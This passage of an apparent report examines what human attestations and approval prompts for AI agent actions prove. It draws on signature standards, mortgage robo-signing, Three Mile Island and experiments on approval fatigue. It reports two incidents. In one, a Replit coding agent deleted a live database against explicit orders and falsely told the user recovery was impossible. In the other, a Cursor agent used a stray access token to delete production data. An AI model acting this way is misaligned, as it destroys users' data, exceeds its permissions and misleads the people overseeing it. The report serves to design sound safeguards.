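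IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them both remain accountable, and it advises companies to settle responsibilities with outside suppliers by contract. This guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't give an injured supplier or customer a legal claim. A deployer should therefore check that its contract doesn't let the developer treat every human approval as a release from liability.

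Dividing responsibility this finely can leave losses that nobody is responsible for. Elish cites the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that no one seems responsible for its failure. A default rule can prevent this by making the deployer bear any loss that nobody else can be shown to have caused, since the deployer chose to use the agent and can stop using it. The company would then gain little by blaming Chen, and would have a financial reason to give Chen enough time to make the call.

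## Does an attestation show that the underlying data are true?

An attestation does not show that the underlying data are true. A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key to sign a particular text, and good controls around it can show who signed and what they agreed to. A signed statement is evidence about the data only if the signer checked the data against something reliable, and the signature does not show whether they did.

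Software often hides this difference by showing one green tick for several claims. If a tick appears beside Jordan Chen's approval of the $2.4 million wire transfer, a colleague might take it as support for any of the claims in this table.

| Claim | What supports it | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| A key signed this exact text | The signature matches the text and the public key | The checking software is faulty |
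| The key belongs to Chen | A record that someone checked Chen's identity when enrolling the key | An administrator enrolled another person's key under Chen's name |
| Chen was present | A touch on the device, with a PIN or fingerprint | A colleague knows the PIN |
| The screen showed what Chen signed | Display software that works from the signed text, and a second screen | The software showed a different account |
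| Chen understood it | Indirect evidence, such as how Chen does in tests | Chen signed without reading |
| Chen meant to authorise it | A deliberate act after seeing the details | Chen thought the touch was only a login |
| The facts behind it are true | Checks against independent sources | The supplier's file is wrong |

A computer can check the first claim with near certainty. The middle claims depend on how the company enrols people, designs its screens and trains its staff, and a signature cannot establish the last one.

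### From a key to a person's decision

A key is tied to a person only when someone enrols it under that person's name. Schrock points out that a company running the approval software can't forge Chen's signature, but if it also controls the directory, it can enrol its own key under Chen's name. The draft therefore calls for the customer's organisation to hold the key that signs the directory, or for a second party to confirm each new entry. NIST's July 2025 authentication guidelines, SP 800-63B-4, include a simpler safeguard. When someone adds a new key or device to an account, the service must notify the account holder through a separate channel, so Chen would find out if an impostor added a key.

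The usual reference for presence is *Web Authentication* (WebAuthn), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its third version, Level 3, became a formal recommendation on 25 August 2026, according to Gervais. Besides the touch that tests for presence, the standard has user verification, which needs something like a PIN or a fingerprint. User verification indicates to the server that the same user came back, but not who that user is. W3C warns that this "user" may be several people who have enrolled their fingerprints on one device or know the same PIN. If a treasury team shares a tablet in this way, the server gets the same result whoever picks it up.

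A fingerprint or face scan helps narrow down who was present, but NIST doesn't treat either as a secret, since anyone can photograph a face or lift a print from a glass. Its guidelines allow biometrics only together with a physical device. The system may match the wrong person in at most one of 10,000 ordinary attempts, and in tests it should accept fewer than 7% of attempts with a fake sample. These limits are reasonable for a login, where the attacker also needs the device, but a company shouldn't record that Chen was present based on a face match alone.

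NIST requires an explicit act at each login, which makes it harder for malware to use a key left plugged into a laptop. But NIST defines authentication intent as only the intent to authenticate or reauthenticate, so Chen's touch on the key doesn't by itself show agreement to the wire transfer.

Schrock's design closes part of this gap. The server normally sends the key a random challenge to sign. In the draft, the challenge is the fingerprint of the approval text, so the touch that proves Chen's presence also signs for that wire. Whether Chen knew the touch would do both depends on what the screen showed.

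It is even harder to show that the person understood what they approved. W3C defines user consent as agreement that includes reading and understanding the prompt, and notes that systems often use a gesture to indicate it. The gesture doesn't show understanding, because a person who understood nothing can make the same one. Gervais acknowledges that even a well-designed process can't prove understanding or freedom from coercion. NIST's current guidelines no longer accept login prompts that ask people to compare two codes and then approve, because people may approve without comparing them.

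A company can collect indirect evidence. Schrock recommends drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the request on the screen doesn't match the real one. If Chen catches nine mismatches out of ten, the company has a reason to trust Chen's signatures in general, but the result doesn't show that Chen read this particular request.

### The display problem

Approvers read a description on a screen and trust the software to sign the same thing, so a signature proves agreement only to what the screen showed. If the screen showed one account and the device signed for another, the signature would still be valid. Schrock calls this the gravest risk in the protocol and concedes that "cryptography cannot prove the rendering was faithful".

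The draft requires the software to build the description from the text it signs, and adds two defences as the stakes rise. For high-value actions, the company fixes the layout of the screen in its policy, and the approver's signature covers that policy. Above a threshold that the company sets, the amount and the payee must also appear in a second place that the operator of the approval software doesn't control, such as a message from the bank to Chen's phone. An attacker would then have to falsify the details in both places.

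Online payments have a similar safeguard. Gervais describes Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft web standard in which the browser, rather than the merchant's page, shows the payment details. The bank then compares the signed details with the payment it expects. This comparison is meant to catch a merchant who gives the bank one amount and the browser another.

Schrock is probably too optimistic about discovering a false display afterwards. According to the draft, any difference between what the screen showed and what the system did is detectable, because the receipt contains the full action that the approver signed. The receipt would reveal that the system executed something other than the signed action. But if the screen was false and the system executed exactly what Chen signed, the receipt matches the payment. The only evidence of a different display may then be Chen's memory, unless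 the second device kept its own copy.

Even an accurate display can show Chen false data. If a fraudster has put a false account number on an invoice, the screen will show the fraudster's account.

### Named people who swore to files they hadn't read

The United States has run a large system in which named people swore to facts about records, and it failed badly even though the law required the signers to have personal knowledge of those facts and a witness to each signature.

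In some US states, a lender has to go to court before it can take a borrower's home. Mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments, usually supported these cases with an affidavit, a written statement in which an employee swore before a notary that the lender held the mortgage and the borrower was behind on payments. Courts routinely decided the cases on paper, without a trial, so the affidavit took the place of a witness's testimony. Foreclosures rose sharply after 2007, and by autumn 2010 there were widespread allegations that the people signing the affidavits hadn't checked anything.

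*A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (Anderson, 2012) reports what auditors at the US housing department found at the five largest servicers of government-insured mortgages. The auditors defined robo-signing as signing documents automatically without verifying the facts. A team leader at Ally Financial testified that he signed up to 10,000 affidavits a month and 400 a day, which allows 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. At Wells Fargo, signers signed hundreds a day, and most checked only that their own name was typed correctly.

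The names and titles on these documents gave little assurance. Wells Fargo and Chase gave employees titles such as vice president only so that they could sign, and the titles carried no other duties or authority. Notaries are supposed to confirm who signed, but some at Wells Fargo notarised unsigned documents or let other people use their stamps. One notary at Bank of America said the bank set a target of 75 to 80 documents an hour and judged him on it. Two of the bank's employees testified that when they raised concerns about notarisation, managers told them to carry on. One of those managers said she didn't recall this.

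The auditors also asked Chase for documents supporting the debts stated in 36 affidavits, and Chase could produce them for only four. Three of those four affidavits were inaccurate. The other 32 may have been accurate, but nobody could show that they were. Chase's software had overwritten some of the records needed to check them.

The *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), by three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS), covered 14 servicers and about 2,800 borrowers' files. Signers often hadn't checked the documents or lacked the knowledge they had sworn to have. Yet the borrowers in the files were seriously behind on their loans, and the servicers generally had the papers to prove their right to foreclose. Where the sums in an affidavit differed from the servicer's records, the difference was typically under $500 and went against the borrower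 in nearly half of these cases.

An affidavit could falsely state that the signer knew the facts and still be right that the borrower had defaulted. The signatures did not make the default claims accurate, because the borrowers would have been just as far behind if nobody had signed. Checking the file mattered most in exceptional cases. Examiners found a small number of foreclosures that should have been stopped, for instance because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy, was legally protected as a member of the armed forces, or had been approved for a trial reduction in payments. A signer who opened the file might have caught some of these.

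Even the reassuring part of that result warrants some caution. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS said the sample was too small to estimate how many foreclosures were wrongful. Examiners worked largely from the servicers' own files and didn't analyse each loan's full payment history. If a servicer had credited a payment to the wrong borrower, the affidavit could match the file even though both were wrong.

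The regulators took formal action against all 14 servicers in April 2011. In testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, the Federal Reserve described "a pattern of misconduct and negligence". In February 2012, the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with the five largest servicers. More than $20 billion of it was relief for borrowers, such as debt reduction and refinancing. The settlement covered foreclosure violations generally, so the sum doesn't measure the harm from false signatures.

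Its terms are more useful to anyone designing an attestation. According to Anderson, signers must now base an affidavit on their own review and personal knowledge, and confirm that they have seen competent and reliable evidence of the default. Servicers must train signers, and may not pay staff by volume in ways that encourage haste. Signers had also claimed personal knowledge in the old affidavits, so the rules on training and pay probably matter more than the new wording. A manager who gets 400 requests a day from a payment agent, each with a box marked "I have verified the above", is in much the same position as the team leader at Ally.

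### Checking a fact and passing on a report

An honest attestation that "I counted the castings" is evidence about the castings. If the person instead attests, just as honestly, that "the warehouse told me the castings arrived," that is evidence about what the warehouse said, and anyone who wants to know about the castings still has to ask how reliable the warehouse is.

Passing on someone else's report is often better than checking in person. A warehouse clerk who unpacked the crates knows more about the delivery than a controller who drives over to look at them. The harm comes from presenting a report as a personal check. A reader who sees the warehouse's receipt and Chen's signed "I confirm delivery" will think that two people looked, when Chen only read the receipt. The robo-signers could have sworn truthfully that "our system shows this borrower owes $182,000". A judge would then have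 known that the evidence was a computer record and could have asked who had checked it.

The errors a signer can catch also depend on what the signer checks the affidavit against. Anderson reports that Chase's outside lawyers sometimes filled in the debt before sending over an affidavit, using figures they had read from Chase's own system. Comparing the affidavit with that system would have caught a typing error, but not a wrong balance in the system, because the affidavit's figure came from there. Checking the balance itself would have required another source, such as the borrower's bank statements.

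### Why a shared source adds no evidence

The same thing happens when an attester relies on a summary written by an AI agent. If the agent misread an invoice, the summary repeats the error, and an attester who trusts the summary attests to the error.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the source matters. A company receives 10,000 invoices, and 100 of them carry a fraudster's account number. Its agent compares each invoice with the company's supplier file and catches 80 of the fraudulent ones. It writes "account matches our records" for the other 20 and for all 9,900 good invoices. In 10 of those 20 cases, the agent made a mistake. In the other 10, the fraudster had already changed both the account and the phone number in the supplier file.

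The odds that an account is right are now 9,900 to 20, or 495 to 1. What the attester's signature adds depends on one ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of signing if the account is right ÷ chance of signing if it is wrong)

An attester who signs whenever the summary looks fine will sign in all of these cases, whether the account is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the signature doesn't change the odds that the account is right. Now suppose the attester calls the supplier, and that a call to a genuine number exposes nine out of ten wrong accounts and never casts doubt on a right one. How much the call changes the odds depends on where the phone number came from.

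| What the attester relies on | Ratio | Wrong accounts signed for | Odds that a signed account is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | 1 | 20 | 495 to 1 |
| A call to the number in the supplier file | 1.8 | 11 | 900 to 1 |
| A call to a number in a contract kept elsewhere | 10 | 2 | 4,950 to 1 |

In the middle row, the attester made a personal check, but the attester and the agent both relied on the supplier file, so neither caught the 10 cases in which the fraudster had altered it. Adding a second approver who reads the same summary would not help, because both approvers would sign the same 20 bad payments.

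Real attesters aren't quite as passive as the one in the first row. Chen may remember that this supplier has always banked in Ohio and wonder about an account in Cyprus. Chen's memory is then a separate source of evidence, so the ratio rises above 1. A signature adds as much evidence as the attester has from sources other than the agent's report.

The screen should keep the agent's explanation separate from the facts. Under Schrock's draft, it must show the agent's reason for asking as plain text without links, in a style that marks it as an unverified claim. Every approver must also see the same statement, so that nobody can tell them different stories. This protects them from manipulation, but if they all rely on that statement, they still share one source.

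### Getting the facts from separate services

Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal of June 2026 takes fact-finding away from both the agent and the approver and gives it to independent services. One of the worked examples is an AI agent that concludes a patient needs a controlled drug. It can't issue the prescription itself, so it goes through four steps:

1. **Declare the intent.** The agent tells a central hub that it wants to prescribe. The hub creates a random identifier for this request and returns a list of the facts it needs.
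2. **Collect signed facts.** The agent contacts the patient-record system, a drug-interaction service, and a service that checks the prescriber's registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the US agency that controls such drugs. Each service signs its answer with its own key, together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. **Apply the rule.** The hub checks every signature and rejects the request if an answer is missing, has expired or belongs to another request. It then applies a rule that somebody wrote in advance. Unless the rule permits the prescription, the hub refuses.
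4. **Act and log.** The hub issues the prescription, or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision and the evidence in a log where changing an old entry would invalidate the later ones.

The rule in the example requires that the interaction service has cleared the drug, the DEA registration is valid, and the patient is at least 18. For a controlled drug, the registration must also cover that class of drug. If the patient has transferred from another provider, the hub must already have carried out a separate request to release the earlier medical records.

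Having the services sign the facts deals well with the problem of relying on the agent's summary. The agent passes the facts on but can't sign its own, because it has none of the services' keys. An agent that wrongly believes a drug is safe can't get the prescription through by sounding confident. An outsider can also check the signatures in the log, rerun the rule and get the same decision.

The main weakness, which Salfeld-Nebgen admits, is that a correctly signed fact can still be false. Suppose the patient takes a sedative bought privately, and no record mentions it. The interaction service works correctly, but it checks the new drug against an incomplete list and signs "cleared". Every signature is valid, the rule permits the prescription, and the patient gets a dangerous combination. Rerunning the rule to check the decision would give the same approval.

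Services that sign with separate keys may still rely on the same data. If the interaction service gets its list of the patient's drugs from the patient-record system, a drug missing from that list affects both services' answers, just as the altered supplier file affected both checks on the invoice. The proposal requires each service to have its own basis for judgement, but the hub can't test this from the signatures, so someone has to trace where each service gets its data.

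Proofs of calculations have a similar limit. To calculate a dose, for example, the agent may run approved code and submit a proof that the code ran correctly. If the patient's recorded weight is wrong, the dose will be wrong even though the proof is valid.

The example also leaves the agent to decide whether the patient needs the drug at all. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this to a doctor who follows every procedure but prescribes for an illegitimate purpose, and suggests adding human review for unusual cases. That would be a sensible division of work, because services are better at confirming registrations and test results, and a person can judge whether the action makes sense and take responsibility for it.

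There is still little evidence for the scheme. Salfeld-Nebgen offers a proof of concept and worked examples but does not measure how many wrong actions it would stop. Collecting several signed facts also takes time and engineering work, which Salfeld-Nebgen accepts may be too much for routine operations.

### What an attester can honestly say about data

An attester can describe what they did, what they saw and whose statements they relied on. For example, an engineer might have to sign an attestation when an agent proposes deleting an old customer table.

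| What the engineer did | An honest statement | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Looked directly | "I searched the table at 14:05 and found no entries after March 2024." | The table had no newer entries at 14:05, if the search was sound |
| Read another system's report | "The backup system reports a full backup at 02:00. I haven't tried restoring it." | The backup system reported success |
| Relied on the agent | "The agent says no other program uses this table. I didn't repeat its search." | The agent said so |
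| Found nothing out | "I don't know whether the finance team still needs these records." | Someone should ask the finance team |

Each statement claims only what the engineer knows when signing, so it remains honest even if the data are wrong or later change. The engineer doesn't know that "the table is unused and backed up," though that statement sounds stronger. If a form requires the engineer to sign "I certify that all the information above is true," an honest engineer must either refuse every request or certify something they can't know, and most will sign, as the mortgage employees did.

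Sometimes the company will want to act even though a fact remains uncertain. The engineer shouldn't confirm that fact just to get the request through the gate. The authorisation should state what is uncertain, as in "I authorise the deletion although nobody has tested the backup." The gate can then check whether this engineer has the authority to accept that risk, or send the request to the owner of the database.

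## Does an attestation show what state a system is in?

An attestation shows only what a person believed about the system when they signed. An engineer who signs "Yes, it is safe to delete" at 14:00 is relying on what they looked at before then, and the system may have changed by the time the deletion happens.

The engineer's belief about the system's state can be wrong in three ways. The report the engineer sees, such as a screen or an agent's message, may be inaccurate. The system can also change between the engineer's check and the deletion. And a "success" reply from the executor may mean only that it accepted the command, not that the command had the intended result.

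### The valve light at Three Mile Island

During the Three Mile Island accident, operators didn't realise for more than two hours that the relief valve had jammed open. According to the Kemeny Commission's official investigation, *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

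The plant had added the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but the light couldn't show whether the valve was stuck. An operator who attested that "the relief valve is closed" would have been honest but wrong. On a form for recording what he had observed, he would have written something narrower, such as "the light shows that the signal to close went out". Someone reading that might have asked whether the valve had closed.

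Other instruments showed signs of the leak. Water and steam escaping through the valve heated the pipe below it, and one emergency procedure listed 200°F in that pipe as a sign of an open valve. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. The shift supervisor remembered about 230°F and attributed it to heat left over from the valve's opening. A small leak had kept the pipe close to 200°F during normal operation for some time, so the staff were used to high readings and this independent measurement was a poor warning of an open valve.

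That morning, an operator also saw that the emergency pumps supplying the steam generators were running. But closed valves blocked both pipes, and nobody noticed for eight minutes that no water was arriving. The commission concluded that this delay added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. To find the problem, the operator would have had to check whether water was reaching the generators instead of whether the pumps were running.

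The operators finally stopped the leak by closing a backup valve. The commission heard conflicting accounts of what prompted them to close it. In two of them, the idea came from someone who hadn't spent the previous two hours relying on the light. In one account, this was a representative of the reactor's manufacturer, on the phone, and in the other it was a supervisor arriving for the next shift.

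### Two databases that coding agents deleted

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, which runs a community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr reports that the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything.

The preview and live versions of the app shared one database, though Lemkin's team had assumed they used separate ones. According to screenshots described by Analytics India Magazine, the agent later said it had seen an empty database and assumed its change would be safe. An agent's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but the shared database is enough to explain how work on a preview could destroy live records.

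The agent then gave Lemkin false information about recovery. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his 19 July post, which says the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Yet Analytics India Magazine reported as fact that nobody could undo the deletion.

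The second case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

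The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Crane says Railway offers no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but the process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious. They agree that this token gave far more access than the job required.

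Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest backup he could use was three months old. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume also deleted its backups, but Railway had separate copies at another site and later recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. Crane's account of the loss was honest but too pessimistic, because he too was relying on a report of the system's state.

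| Subject | What someone believed | What was true | Would an attestation have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr's environment | The preview had its own database | The preview and the live app shared one | Only if the screen listed what was using the database |
| SaaStr's recovery | A rollback was impossible | It worked | Only if someone had to try a rollback first |
| PocketOS's environment | According to the agent, the deletion would affect only staging | The volume held live data | Yes, if Railway supplied the environment's name |
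| PocketOS's permissions | The token was for managing domains | It could delete volumes | Probably not, since nobody had reason to ask |
| PocketOS's backups | The newest usable copy was three months old | Railway had recoverable copies elsewhere | Partly, if someone had to restore a recent backup first |

A gate that neither agent could bypass would probably have stopped both deletions for the simpler reason that nobody wanted them. Lemkin had forbidden any changes, and Crane hadn't asked for a deletion. Either of them could have refused without knowing anything about the databases.

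The factual half of the attestation matters more when the person does want something deleted. If Lemkin had wanted to clear what he thought was a preview database, he could have signed "this is not the live database" in good faith. Crane recommends making people type a volume's name before they can delete it. That would help if the name described the contents, as "customers-live" would. But the agent's request identified the volume only by a code beginning 3d2c42fb, and a person can't tell from that what is stored there.

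The people who run a system can also be wrong about what it allows. Crane says Railway's chief executive told him that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible." At the time, deleting a volume through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but a deletion command sent by software took effect immediately. An attester who knew only the dashboard could have honestly vouched for an undo period that didn't apply to the agent's request.

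### When the system changes after approval

A state version is a number or fingerprint that changes whenever the system concerned changes. If an attestation names the version that the person reviewed, the executor can detect some later changes. Suppose an agent proposes deleting an old storage volume called archive-7:

1. At 14:00, the executor reports that the volume is at version 41 and that no service is using it. An engineer approves the deletion, and the attestation includes the number 41.
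2. At 14:06, another team connects an invoicing service to the volume, and the version becomes 42.
3. At 14:07, the agent presents the attestation. The executor compares 41 with 42 and refuses to delete the volume.
4. The engineer receives a new request, which now shows the invoicing service.

The signature was valid and named the right volume, and an approval valid for fifteen minutes would not have expired for another eight. Without the version number, the executor would have deleted a volume that was in use.

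The executor must compare the versions and start the deletion as one step, with no other change allowed in between. Otherwise the invoicing service could connect after the comparison but before the deletion starts. If the agent or the gate makes the comparison instead, the volume can also change while the request travels to the executor.

How much the comparison catches depends on what the version tracks.

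| What happens | Does the executor refuse? |
|---|---|
| A service connects after 14:00 | Yes |
| A colleague saves the only copy of a contract on the volume after 14:00 | Only if the version tracks the volume's contents |
| A service connects after 14:00, then disconnects before 14:07 | Yes, if the version is a counter. No, if it is a fingerprint of the list of connected services |
| Someone deletes the volume's only backup, stored elsewhere | No |
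| The company's lawyers order staff to keep the data | No |
| A yearly tax job will need the volume in January | No |
| The volume already held live data at 14:00, but the engineer thought it was a test | No |

In the third row, a counter would go from 41 to 42 to 43, but a fingerprint of the list would return to its earlier value once the service disconnected. A counter is therefore safer when a temporary connection could matter, for example because the service left files behind.

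The last row resembles what happened at PocketOS. The volume held live data before the agent acted, so its version could have stayed the same, in which case the comparison would have passed. A matching version shows that nothing it tracks has changed since the approval, so the comparison would not catch a mistake the engineer had already made at 14:00.

A busy database may change many times a second, so an approval tied to its full contents would be out of date before it reached the executor. For such a system, the version could track only the settings and the connected services. The attestation could also name a separate version for the backup, so that deleting the backup would invalidate the approval too.

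### Testing the system before the action

A gate can make its report of a system's state more accurate by reading that state from the executor. For archive-7, the approval screen should get the environment, the connected services and the time of the last write from the system that hosts the volume, not from the agent's summary. At Three Mile Island, the equivalent would have been a sensor on the valve itself. But the host's own screen can also mislead, as Railway's did when it made recoverable backups look unavailable.

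Some evidence suggests that better information about a system's state helps an automated check. Anthropic strengthened the check in Claude Code mainly by giving it more context, including whether a code repository is public and what state its files are in. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had tested the check with synthetic attacks, and the share of these that the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Better information about state can't be credited with the whole improvement, because the changes also included new rules for handling data and Anthropic had already seen some of the attacks.

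A dry run goes further by having the executor report what a command would do without carrying it out. For a deletion, the report could list the volume, its size, the services that would lose access and any backups that would be deleted with it. If Railway had offered a dry run for the command that PocketOS's agent used, the output could have shown that the backups were at risk.

A dry run must not change the live system. The Register reports that Lemkin found Replit couldn't guarantee that it would run a unit test (a check on a small piece of code) without deleting a database. The executor should therefore enforce the restriction itself, for example by using an account without write or delete permission for the dry run. The prediction also covers only the systems the executor has information about, so it would miss a finance department spreadsheet that takes figures from the volume once a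 quarter.

Railway already had a similar feature for changes made through its ordinary product. Abdelwahab says it collects proposed changes and lets the user inspect or discard them before they take effect. The agent bypassed it by sending its command directly to an older part of Railway's software. A preview protects a system only if every way of taking an action requires it.

The best evidence that a backup works is a restored copy. A "backup completed" message shows only that the backup program finished. The program may have copied the wrong folder or written a file that nobody can open. Restoring the backup to a separate place tests for both problems and shows how old the copy is. The company should also confirm that the planned deletion can't also delete the backup.

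A restore test takes time, and its result can go out of date. If the engineer restores a copy at 10:00 and someone deletes the backup at 13:00, the statement "I restored it this morning" is still true but no longer shows that a backup exists. Just before deleting the original data, the executor should confirm that the same backup is still there.

### The last moment before execution

Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that an expiry time limits the gap between checking a fact and using it but doesn't close it. A regulator could revoke a doctor's licence before the evidence for it expires, or a newer software build could replace the one that passed its tests. For facts that can change abruptly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends a very short window or a new check immediately before execution.

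Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relevant change happens at random once per eight-hour working day on average. If each approval waits for its whole window before the executor acts, the chance that something changes in the meantime is:

| Time between check and action | Chance of a change |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.1% |
| 5 minutes | 1.0% |
| 1 second | 0.0035%, or about 1 in 29,000 |

Shortening the window from fifteen minutes to five removes about two-thirds of the risk but gives the engineer less time to investigate. A machine that repeats the check a second before the deletion removes almost all of the risk without hurrying anyone. The machine can repeat only the checks it was built to make, so this calculation doesn't apply to the lawyers' order or the January tax job.

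A re-check is more flexible than a version comparison. A version comparison blocks the action if anything tracked has changed, even something harmless such as a new label on the volume. A re-check tests only the conditions that matter, such as "no service is connected" and "last night's backup still exists". But somebody has to think of those conditions in advance, and a version comparison can catch a change that nobody expected, so both are worth using for a large deletion.

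### Checking what actually happened

After the action, someone or something has to check the result without relying on the executor's reply. If the executor reports that it has deleted archive-7, a separate monitor should confirm that the volume is gone, that the backup remains and that the company's other services still work.

A success message can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that data is gone when it still exists. Since the PocketOS deletion, Railway has sensibly delayed all volume deletions by 48 hours, including those requested by software, so that customers can undo them. Suppose a company has promised to erase a customer's personal data. An employee who sees that the deletion request succeeded and attests "we have erased the data" would be wrong for another two days. The employee can truthfully attest to having requested the deletion, and someone can confirm the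 erasure later.

The delay also makes a check after the action more useful, provided the check happens before the delay ends. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour undo period would have been ample. A company that looks for missing data only at the end of the month would not benefit from the delay.

Signed records also need checking. In Salfeld-Nebgen's prescribing example, a signed receipt serves as proof that the hub released a transferred patient's records. The receipt is good evidence of the release, but the new clinic could still have received an empty file, so someone there should open the records before a doctor relies on them.

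The agent that took the action shouldn't be the only one to check it. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the same system may act and then produce the explanation and validation used to justify its action. They reviewed 63 public documents and found that 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only four clearly showed an independent validator and only two clearly showed a means of recovery.

SaaStr's case shows why independence also matters for recovery. Lemkin nearly lost the chance to restore his data because he first asked the agent whether a rollback was possible. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced that the company would improve the rollback system and automatically separate development databases from live ones. That separation is more dependable than asking customers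 to vouch for which database the agent is changing, because they no longer have to know.

### What to leave to a machine

A machine should test anything it can read from the system and that may change before execution. A person should attest to the decision itself and to facts that no system records.

| Question about archive-7 | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Which environment is it in, and what is connected to it? | The executor, from its own records |
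| What else would the deletion remove? | The executor, through a dry run |
| Has the volume changed since the approval? | The executor, at the moment of deletion |
| Does the backup work? | A machine restores it, and a person who knows the data opens the copy |
| Does anyone still need the data? | A person, after asking the teams that might |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | A person with authority over the data |
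| Did the deletion have the intended effect? | A separate monitor, with a person checking effects that it can't measure |

The backup needs both an automated check and a person's check. A program can count the restored files and compare their fingerprints, but it may not be set up to check that the 2023 contracts are among them. Someone from the legal team would quickly notice if they were missing.

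An attestation for archive-7 could then avoid vouching for the volume's condition at 14:07, which the engineer can't know at 14:00. All the details in this model are invented:

> I authorise one deletion of archive-7, provided that it is still at version 41, no service is connected to it and backup 806 still exists. The executor must check these conditions when it deletes the volume. At 13:40, I opened the copy restored from backup 806 and found the 2023 contracts. At 13:50, the head of finance told me that her team no longer uses the volume. I did not ask the tax team. I signed this at 14:00.

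The executor can enforce the first two sentences. The line about the tax team gives the data owner a reason to hold the request and make one more call, which might uncover the January job.

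## Do people who must approve actions catch the wrong ones?

People who must approve actions often miss the wrong ones. In the largest experiment so far, people approving a coding agent's commands let through about six out of seven dangerous ones. But that experiment tested quick, anonymous approvals of frequent requests, and nobody seems to have run a comparable trial of signed attestations. The evidence on what distinguishes an attestation from a click, such as personal accountability, is mixed and comes mostly from flight simulators, hospital wards and psychology experiments.

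### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

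The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error on their 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

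| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have stopped about 16, so the commands the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only slightly more than the 937 the reviewer stopped alone.

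The testers also did worse as their sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. But it's unclear from Anthropic's article whether the vendor chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. If the testers who clicked fastest got through the most prompts, part of the drop may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

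The article also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. A reviewer who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless, so the catch rate means little without the refusal rate for harmless commands.

### What people approve in their own work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Users could approve this often without being careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

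People's settings are better evidence that they are tired of the prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Anthropic's usage data from February 2026 show that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who have used it for 750 sessions do so in over 40%.

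The same experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They have partly replaced approving each action with watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That seems sensible for file edits, since the user can stop the agent and restore the earlier version, but it would be a poor way to supervise wire transfers, which are hard to reverse.

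Incident reports show a similar pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and people's files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports fell into both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

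Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be approving out of fatigue. A company that turns a user's forty approvals of an action into a standing mandate could be authorizing future actions because she was tired.

### Why users reject so many plans

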